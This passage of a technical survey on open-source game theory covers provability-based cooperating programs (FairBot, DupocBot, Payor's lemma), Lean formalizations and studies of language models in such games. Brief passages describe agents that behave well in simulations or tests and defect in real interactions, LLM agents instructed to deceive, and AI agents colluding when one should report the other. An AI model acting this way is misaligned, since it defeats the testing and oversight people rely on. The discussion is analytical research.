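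A program that does well against every modal agent may still be easy for other kinds of opponents to exploit. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves exactly as FairBot does. But an opponent that compares source code can be written to cooperate only with FairBot, and JustBot will then cooperate with this opponent and get nothing.

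Barasz and colleagues hoped that some weaker standard might still pick out a best modal agent. In a comment below Arbital's article, a researcher working on decision theory concluded that the evidence was against any deeply useful standard of this kind. The researcher had moved on to logical inductors, which can do more than provability logic allows, and still saw modal agents as a way to study and illustrate a few basic concepts, but "not an essential part of MIRI's current research direction".

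The proofs show that programs can cooperate safely without being copies of each other, which CliqueBot could not do. They do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Barasz and colleagues answered that question "no, not yet", which seems fair. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one obvious outcome to agree on. If three programs had to divide a prize by majority vote, each would have to choose a division before it could look for a proof that the others would accept it.

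### Payor's lemma

Some researchers returned to the subject when James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2023) presented the result as Payor's lemma: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch explained the lemma by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The proof uses facts (a) and (b) about the provability box, given earlier with Löb's theorem:

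1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from any premise. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by (a) and (b). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), from step 4 by (a). The group is provably trustworthy.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

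The proof of Löb's theorem also needed fact (c) and a self-referring sentence from the diagonal lemma. Payor's lemma needs neither.

Critch applied Payor's lemma to three programs, each of which may use a different formal system that extends PA. Let E be "all three programs cooperate", and let □φ mean that all three systems prove φ. Facts (a) and (b) still hold. Each program cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. So if all three systems prove □E → E, all three programs cooperate, or in symbols, □(□E → E) → E. PA can verify this from the programs' code, so E follows by Payor's lemma.

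According to Critch, this makes the proof of group cooperation about three times shorter, with roughly 6 lines of logic instead of 18, though the 18 include a proof of Löb's theorem. If that theorem is already known, the argument for three FairBots is almost as short as the one for two. If each cooperates when it proves that the other two will, then a proof of E in all three systems makes all three cooperate. This gives □E → E, and E follows by Löb's theorem. A shorter argument would matter most for programs with a proof budget, but Critch had not yet worked out the details for those.

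One reader of Critch's post noticed that □E → E, where E says that the whole group cooperates, is also true if E has no proof, because its premise is then false. A program would therefore cooperate if it proved that E had no proof. The reply was that a consistent system cannot prove this. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that E had no proof would also prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If all three programs use PA, then by Löb's theorem a proof of □E → E means there is a proof of E, so each program cooperates only if everyone does.

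This defence fails if one program's system is stronger than another's. Suppose the first program uses PA+1, the second uses PA, and the third is DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove E only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA has no proof of E, which means that □E is false. PA+1 therefore proves □E → E, and the first program cooperates even though DefectBot defects.

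### Whether Payor's rule gives a new FairBot

Under Payor's rule for two players, a program cooperates if PA proves □A → B, where A is "I cooperate" and B is "my opponent cooperates". *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains this in terms of betrayal. A program betrays its opponent if the opponent provably cooperates and the program defects. Under the rule, then, a program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will not betray it.

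If an opponent provably cooperates, then it provably does not betray anyone in this match, so a program that follows this rule cooperates in return. Such a program therefore never betrays its opponent. PA can prove this from the program's code, so when two such programs meet, each finds the proof it needs and cooperates. In *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the same writer had found this argument much easier to picture than the one from Löb's theorem, because it requires imagining only what the opponent would conclude about you, while Löb's argument goes twice as deep.

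The new program turned out to be just FairBot, however. Suppose a program following Payor's rule finds a proof of □A → B. It then cooperates, and PA can prove this by retracing the search, so PA proves A. By fact (a), PA also proves □A, which together with □A → B gives a proof of B. The program therefore cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Conversely, it cooperates whenever PA proves B, because a proof of B is easily extended to a proof of □A → B. In July 2026 the writer published a follow-up, acknowledging in its title that the "Payorian FairBot" was the original one. Showing that every program which fits FairBot's original definition also fits the betrayal definition still requires Löb's theorem.

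Payor's lemma therefore explains more clearly why FairBots cooperate, but with unlimited proofs it does not enable any new cooperation between two programs. Demski thought it might if agents used probabilities instead of proofs. Löb's theorem fails for probabilities because a forecaster can be nearly certain that its forecasts are accurate without expecting rain tomorrow. Payor's lemma looked more promising, and without Löb's theorem there is no reason to expect the two to give the same results. Yudhister Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argued that a version of the lemma holds in the probabilistic logic that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, but Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused". Demski had not yet found how to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty.

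## Working out who cooperates when proofs have a length limit

No computer could run the FairBots described above, because they may search for proofs of any length. Against DefectBot, FairBot would search forever and never make a move. A program that has to finish needs a proof budget k, the maximum length of the proofs it may search for. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures length in characters rather than lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

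DupocBot(k) is FairBot with a budget. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", is its mirror image:

```
def DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent(DupocBot(k)) = C":
        return C
    return D

def CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent(CupodBot(k)) = D":
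        return D
    return C
```

A program with a proof budget can use a true statement only if the statement has a short enough proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the example of CupodBot against DefectBot. The proof that DefectBot defects is easy but longer than ten characters, so CupodBot(10) doesn't find it and cooperates, while CupodBot(1,000,000,000) finds it and defects. If the formal system is sound, then at every budget DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

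Two FairBots cooperate because Löb's theorem guarantees that the required proof exists, but for two DupocBots the proof must also fit within k symbols.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch proved that if a formal system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then it also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold. The theorem still holds if the proof-length limit is smaller than k, as long as the limit grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

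The formal system has to meet four conditions, given here in the simpler form that Critch and colleagues use:

- It can describe any computation, as PA can.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols. In the notation used earlier for PA, 3 is S(S(S(0))), so writing k takes more than k symbols, and no proof that mentions k would fit the budget. In binary, a million takes only 20 digits.
- It allows abbreviations, so a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
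- If φ has a proof of k symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using at most some fixed multiple of k symbols.

Now let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". From the program's code, the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k), because DupocBot cooperates if it finds the proof. The rest of the argument follows the original proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths:

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a statement q(k) that is equivalent to "if q(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)".
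2. Suppose q(k) has such a proof. The system can then prove that it has one, and combine the two proofs into a proof of p(k). The result is a fixed multiple of √k symbols long, plus a fixed multiple of log k. For large k this is less than k, so DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. Therefore p(k) is true.
3. Step 2 has established "if q(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)", which is q(k) itself. This one argument, of fixed length, proves q(k) for every large k.
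4. To prove q(k) for a particular k, the system only has to add a few lines that put the number k into the general argument. This costs about log k more symbols, so for large k the whole proof is shorter than √k.
5. By steps 2 and 4, p(k) is true for every large k.

These lengths differ widely. If k is a trillion, √k is a million, and k takes only 40 binary digits to write. Steps 1 to 5 are a single argument of fixed length, so for large k the proof of p(k) fits within the budget, and both DupocBots find it and cooperate. If k is too small, they find no proof and defect.

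Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and its limit must be higher when the opponent's code is long. Any two such programs cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that two of these programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

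Even with a limit on proof length, trying every possible proof in turn would take far too long, but the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both DupocBots start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Programmers who had not agreed on a proof beforehand would need a more efficient search. Critch and colleagues left open the problem of getting two DupocBots to cooperate on an ordinary computer.

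### Two surprising matches

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against its copy. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that it defects. Most expected a regress, in which each program must prove that the other proves that the first one proves, and so on, until the budget runs out. The statement q(k) avoids the regress by referring to itself.

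Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot seems the kinder program because it cooperates by default. This follows from the same theorem with C and D exchanged. A proof that both defect would make them defect, so for large k such a proof exists and they find it. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to open their inner workings to each other should first adopt policies like DupocBot's. Otherwise, two organisations that have been cooperating only because they lacked information may each discover that the other is ready to defect.

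The other surprise is that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so one might expect neither copy to cooperate, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. But a short proof that both cooperate would also prove the implication that each searches for, and so would make both cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that they do cooperate. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

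### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, but this doesn't prove that they choose opposite actions, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if a formal system used 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, the mirror image of a proof might be slightly longer than the original and exceed the length limit.

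In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Colomban Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in November 2026 by choosing a system in which the exchange is exact. The system adds two symbols to PA, one for each action. An added axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The same axiom with the two symbols swapped is also an axiom. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with every symbol counted equally.

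The argument then takes four steps:

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of PA do not contain them, the extra axiom becomes its mirror image, and the rules of inference treat both symbols alike. The result is a valid proof of the mirror-image sentence, with exactly the same length.
2. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code. The mirror image of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" is therefore "DupocBot defects against CupodBot".
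3. DupocBot searches for a proof of the first sentence, and CupodBot searches for a proof of the second with the same budget. By step 1, either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

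Step 2 has a hidden technical problem. Sentences of arithmetic refer to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the two action symbols in a sentence does not change those numbers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that contains the action symbols. The names of DupocBot and CupodBot use the same code number but list the two symbols in opposite orders, so exchanging the symbols turns each name into the other.

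This result holds at every budget, whereas the results from Löb's theorem hold only at large ones. With the payoffs used above, DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets nothing. But the proof covers only systems with this symmetry and programs with equal budgets. A DupocBot with a vastly larger budget might prove that CupodBot's search fails, and would then cooperate.

### Why a failed search can be expensive to prove

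In that match, CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot finds no proof of this. CupodBot cooperates only because its own search failed. Anyone can check the proof found by a successful search, but showing that a search failed requires showing that none of the possible texts up to length k is a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving a program defects after its proof search fails can take more than k symbols. AntiBot looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. The system is sound, so the search must fail and AntiBot defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows this. A proof that the search fails needs only a short extension to prove that AntiBot defects. The extended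 proof must be longer than k symbols, so the original cannot be much shorter than k.

Some matches depend on exactly how long such proofs are. DBot, for instance, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that DBot cooperates. To do that, it has to prove that its own search, which is also limited to k symbols, would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

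A proof of this kind would nearly be a proof that the system is consistent up to length k. If the system had a proof of a contradiction a little shorter than k, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, because a contradiction implies everything. Ruling out a proof that DefectBot cooperates therefore also rules out the shorter proof of a contradiction.

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n. It can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every text of at most n symbols, but much shorter proofs exist. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the known bounds on the shortest proof in PA: Harvey Friedman proved that it has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero, and Pavel Pudlák proved that its length is at most a polynomial in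 n. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák's upper bound also holds for a large class of other natural systems. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that the lower bound comes from adapting Gödel's argument to proofs of limited length.

These limits are too far apart to determine the outcome of the match. If ε were 1/2 and the polynomial were n², the shortest proof of Con(1,000,000) would have between a thousand and a trillion symbols, and DupocBot would need a proof of about a million. Whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols is the bounded consistency problem. Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer, so they prove two conditional results. If DupocBot's search finds the proof it needs, both programs cooperate, and the system can prove its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols. If the search fails, DupocBot defects and DBot cooperates.

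Whether a PrudentBot with a budget cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copy depends on the same problem. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for one of its tests, but here every program uses the same system. A program that could also assume the consistency of that system would have a short proof that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails. These outcomes therefore depend on which systems the programs may use and on an unsolved problem in logic. If one program had a stronger system, the others would also find that program harder to reason about. Pudlák conjectured that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of limited consistency for the stronger system that takes its consistency as an axiom.

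### Proofs checked in Lean

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues gave readers an exercise, marked "easy", about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, since CooperateBot never defects. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then the premise "I cooperate" is provably false, and a false premise implies anything, so a slightly longer proof establishes the implication and DIMCID defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it therefore defects whatever its opponent does. The agent that took $5 instead of $10 earlier failed in the same way. The correction also settled another open problem, because DupocBot must defect against a program that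 always defects.

To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to produce. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so a proof's correctness does not depend on who or what wrote it. The code adds no axioms to Lean's standard ones. It builds on Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic, and rests on ten new definitions, including those for the system's axioms, the length of a proof, and what it means for a program to play an action. A reader who trusts Lean and Foundation still has to check that these ten definitions match the intended concepts.

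About 96,000 of the lines prove a weaker version of a single assumption made by Critch and colleagues, that proving the existence of a k-symbol proof takes at most a fixed multiple of k symbols. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a limit that is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because Löb's argument needs the limit only for proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k. With logarithms to base 2, for example, (log k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The budget at which two DupocBots start to cooperate may be far smaller, but the theorem does not give a figure.

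The formalization covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against a copy of itself. It determines the outcome for 69 of them. The other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem, and Lean has checked what happens in each pair whichever way that problem is resolved. The programs' searches are finite but far too slow to run, so the theorems establish what each program would do.

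*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes another Lean formalization, of nine programs whose proof searches also have budgets. It gives proofs written by hand for the 45 pairs, then presents a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem about its matches, with a Lean-checked proof. Working on its own, the system re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems. This is good evidence that language models can take over much of the routine work, although people had already shown that all 45 were provable. A new program might lead to an undecided match, such as DupocBot against DBot, where the first task is to find out what can be proved.

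### Equilibria among eight programs

Once the outcome of every match is known, choosing a program becomes an ordinary game. Duclaux and colleagues analysed this game for eight programs that can read each other's full code. They changed the payoffs slightly. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1.

Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run their opponents instead of searching for proofs:

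- TitForTatBot does what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. Among the rest, it cooperates with those that cooperate with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies its opponent's action.

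How DupocBot plays against DBot and EBot depends on the bounded consistency problem. In their main analysis, Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot does not find the proofs it needs in these matches and therefore defects.

Players may also choose among programs at random, with fixed probabilities. This usually produces infinitely many equilibria, so the researchers list the extreme ones, whose strategies can be mixed to give the rest. The 21 extreme equilibria fall into three groups. Within a group, any strategy listed for one player forms an equilibrium with any strategy listed for the other.

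| Group | Strategies | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Points for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 DupocBot | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

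The fractions in the first group show how often a player must punish defection to sustain cooperation. Suppose one player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A rival who switches to DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If the probability of DupocBot were any lower, the rival would score more by switching. TitForTatBot also punishes DefectBot, but OBot can exploit TitForTatBot, while DupocBot defects against OBot. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

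Players may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs. All of them ended in full cooperation with DupocBot still present. In 955 it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and in 8 it was the only program left. Full defection is fragile because a few DupocBots among many DefectBots get 0 points against a DefectBot, as another DefectBot would, but 2 when they meet each other.

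The result changes somewhat with the choice of programs. Removing CupodBot did not change the final outcome. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One troll defects only against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population reached full cooperation again. In all these sets of programs, the three groups of equilibria had the same chances of cooperation as in the table.

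Changing the assumption about the bounded consistency problem has a similar effect. If DupocBot does find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. The nine programs in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* also have a range of cooperative equilibria that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

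These libraries are small, and researchers picked the programs by hand. The simulations also don't deduct points for proof searches. Critch and colleagues had suggested that population studies should penalize PrudentBot for its extra search, and a penalty could matter for DupocBot too. Where everyone cooperates, DupocBot earns the same as CooperateBot, so even a small penalty would make DupocBot less common. If CooperateBot came to make up more than two-thirds of such a population, DefectBot could invade, because it would earn more than 2 points per match.

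## Applying open-source games to language models and partly visible agents

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that such a proof may be difficult or impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network. An agent facing a network therefore needs another way to predict what it will do.

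### Running the other program

The closest substitute for proving what a program will do is to run it, but two programs that run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. With ε at 5%, it looks like this:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability 0.05:
        return C
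    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a decision takes 20 runs on average. The last copy in the chain cooperates, so the copy that ran it also cooperates, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

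Two copies also form a program equilibrium. Take the payoffs used earlier for FairBot: 2 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector, whose victim gets 0. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1. A player who switches to a program that cooperates half the time averages 1.55. Both averages are lower than the 2 points from full cooperation.

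GroundedFairBot doesn't need to analyse its opponent's code, so it can play against a neural network. But 20 runs of a large model could take a lot of compute, and the simulated opponent must behave as it would in the real match. A network that could recognise a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real match.

With three players, each program has to run two others. At the same ε, each run starts 1.9 more runs on average, so the tenth generation contains about 600 runs and the process may never end. Running just one opponent, chosen at random, restores the single chain of runs, but the program may not be able to tell who is to blame for a defection. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish either of the others. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

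Their solution gives every program the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list, where their counts are lower, and responds to what they do. The counts keep falling, so every chain of simulations ends. With a shared list, these programs can sustain any payoffs the players could jointly achieve, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can, and nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

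### Language models that read and write strategies

Programmers have had little success writing programs that analyse each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In a later tournament, which Filan (2026) describes in the podcast episode *49*, many entries simply searched the opponent's code for a string that signalled cooperation.

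In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models read such code better. They gave twelve models 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is played over many rounds. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. In the hardest version, the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string, so that a model could not recognise a well-known strategy by its name.

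| Model | Original names, direct answer | Original names, step-by-step reasoning | Scrambled names, direct answer | Scrambled names, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini (always reasons first) | – | 87.6% | – | 84.2% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the strongest models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but even o4-mini got one program in eight wrong. The test is also easier than an open-source game, because the opponent is always the same simple program and never reacts.

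In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a new Python program, and the programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Each agent could read its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to deceive where it helped. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two when the opponent takes one.

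All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The other types exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while a population in the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

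The submitted programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to each other when they wrote new programs. A language model judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. These results are weak evidence about the one-shot game, because a program that plays ten rounds can reward and punish earlier moves, and so can sustain cooperation without reading any code.

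*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* explains why the players exchange code rather than network weights. Networks that behave identically can have very different weights, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not the output. A network that took another's weights as input would also have to be very large, and the other network would then have to grow to read the first one's weights.

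In the paper's method, o4-mini reads the opponent's program and writes one in response, then revises it using error messages and the scores from trial games. The players then swap roles. The method quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games. In one, both players get 11 points if they make the right pair of choices, but each loses 30 for some mismatches. On a harder task, in which two agents must meet to collect food, the average score was unstable and fell in the later steps. In all of these tasks the players succeed or fail together, so the results do not show whether the method can sustain cooperation when a player could gain by betraying the other.

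In Glass, players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model determines what each strategy implies. One player, the dictator, sees the other player's strategy and then either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. Every strategy plays both roles against every other. Of nine strategies, Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it, came first. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

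When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its text is consistent with both sharing and taking. The same ambiguity arises when two FairBots meet, but Löb's theorem resolves it. Here the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose, and it chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 made the same choice and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Despite this agreement, the cooperation between the two Mirrors depends on a tendency of the judges, not on anything in the strategy. A judge can also misread a strategy and share with a player who will take everything, whereas a FairBot that finds no proof defects.

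### Players that choose numbers instead of programs

Neural networks learn by making small adjustments to their weights, and proof search has no close equivalent to this. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) therefore replaces programs with numbers. In its simplest model, player 1 chooses a number θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂, both within fixed limits. Player 1 then cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number.

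Suppose both numbers start at zero and player 1 raises θ₁ slightly. Player 1 becomes a little more likely to cooperate, and player 2's chance of cooperating rises by γ times as much. With the payoffs used above, each percentage point added to player 1's chance of cooperating lowers player 1's expected payoff by 0.01 points, and each percentage point added to player 2's chance raises it by 0.02. Raising θ₁ therefore increases player 1's expected payoff if 2γ is greater than 1. As a result, two selfish learners that start near zero move towards cooperation if the coupling γ is above one half and towards defection if it is below. Todorov and colleagues prove a general formula for this threshold, and their simulations matched it closely.

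They also used a small neural network to combine the two numbers. The players learned to cooperate when the network began with strong coupling. When it began with none and had to learn the coupling as well, they did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent cooperation.

Much of the cooperation in the model also comes from its assumptions, because no player can opt out of the coupling. If γ is 1.5, a player who picks the lowest number while the opponent picks the highest will still cooperate more than half the time. In an ordinary open-source game, that player could submit DefectBot and always defect.

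### Players that know only part of the other's program

In practice, an agent may be able to question another AI system but not see its weights, or may know only which company made it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program in a known library, and the designer of the game decides how much the belief reveals.

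To use such a belief, DupocBot needs a caution level α. For each candidate opponent, the modified program searches for a proof that the candidate would cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α. If it assigns 80% probability to CooperateBot and 20% to DefectBot, it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.9. The proofs are still correct, but the program can now lose to a defector because the real opponent may be DefectBot.

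Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial information is useless when both players have *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they choose. In that case, equilibria in which each player submits a single program have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria of the ordinary game in which each player picks one action directly, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

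To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Player 1 could switch to a program that looks the same but defects. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so player 1 would gain from the switch, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.

If an opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can cooperate on those and defect on any others. Testing deters such defection only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction. GroundedFairBot's simulations depend on the same condition.

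Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the beliefs revealed about the opponent, using the eight programs from their earlier analysis. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removes. Some beliefs made it hard to tell apart programs that behaved similarly, while others made it hard to tell apart programs with similar-looking code.

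| Caution level | Transparency needed, beliefs based on behaviour | Transparency needed, beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution level of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was full defection when transparency was 0.47. Raising transparency to 0.48 produced a fully cooperative equilibrium, which every simulated population reached. Below that threshold, populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

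These figures assume that DupocBot does not find the proofs that depend on the bounded consistency problem. If it does, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues did not prove that more transparency always helps. Cooperation between AI agents can also be unwanted, for example when one of them is supposed to report the other's misconduct.

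Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested a much cruder kind of partial information on language models. Before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of trials, and less at higher scores.

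Many models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. Suppose that when a model switches from defecting to cooperating, the opponent also switches with probability b and otherwise keeps defecting. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because the model's switch does not cause the opponent to do anything.

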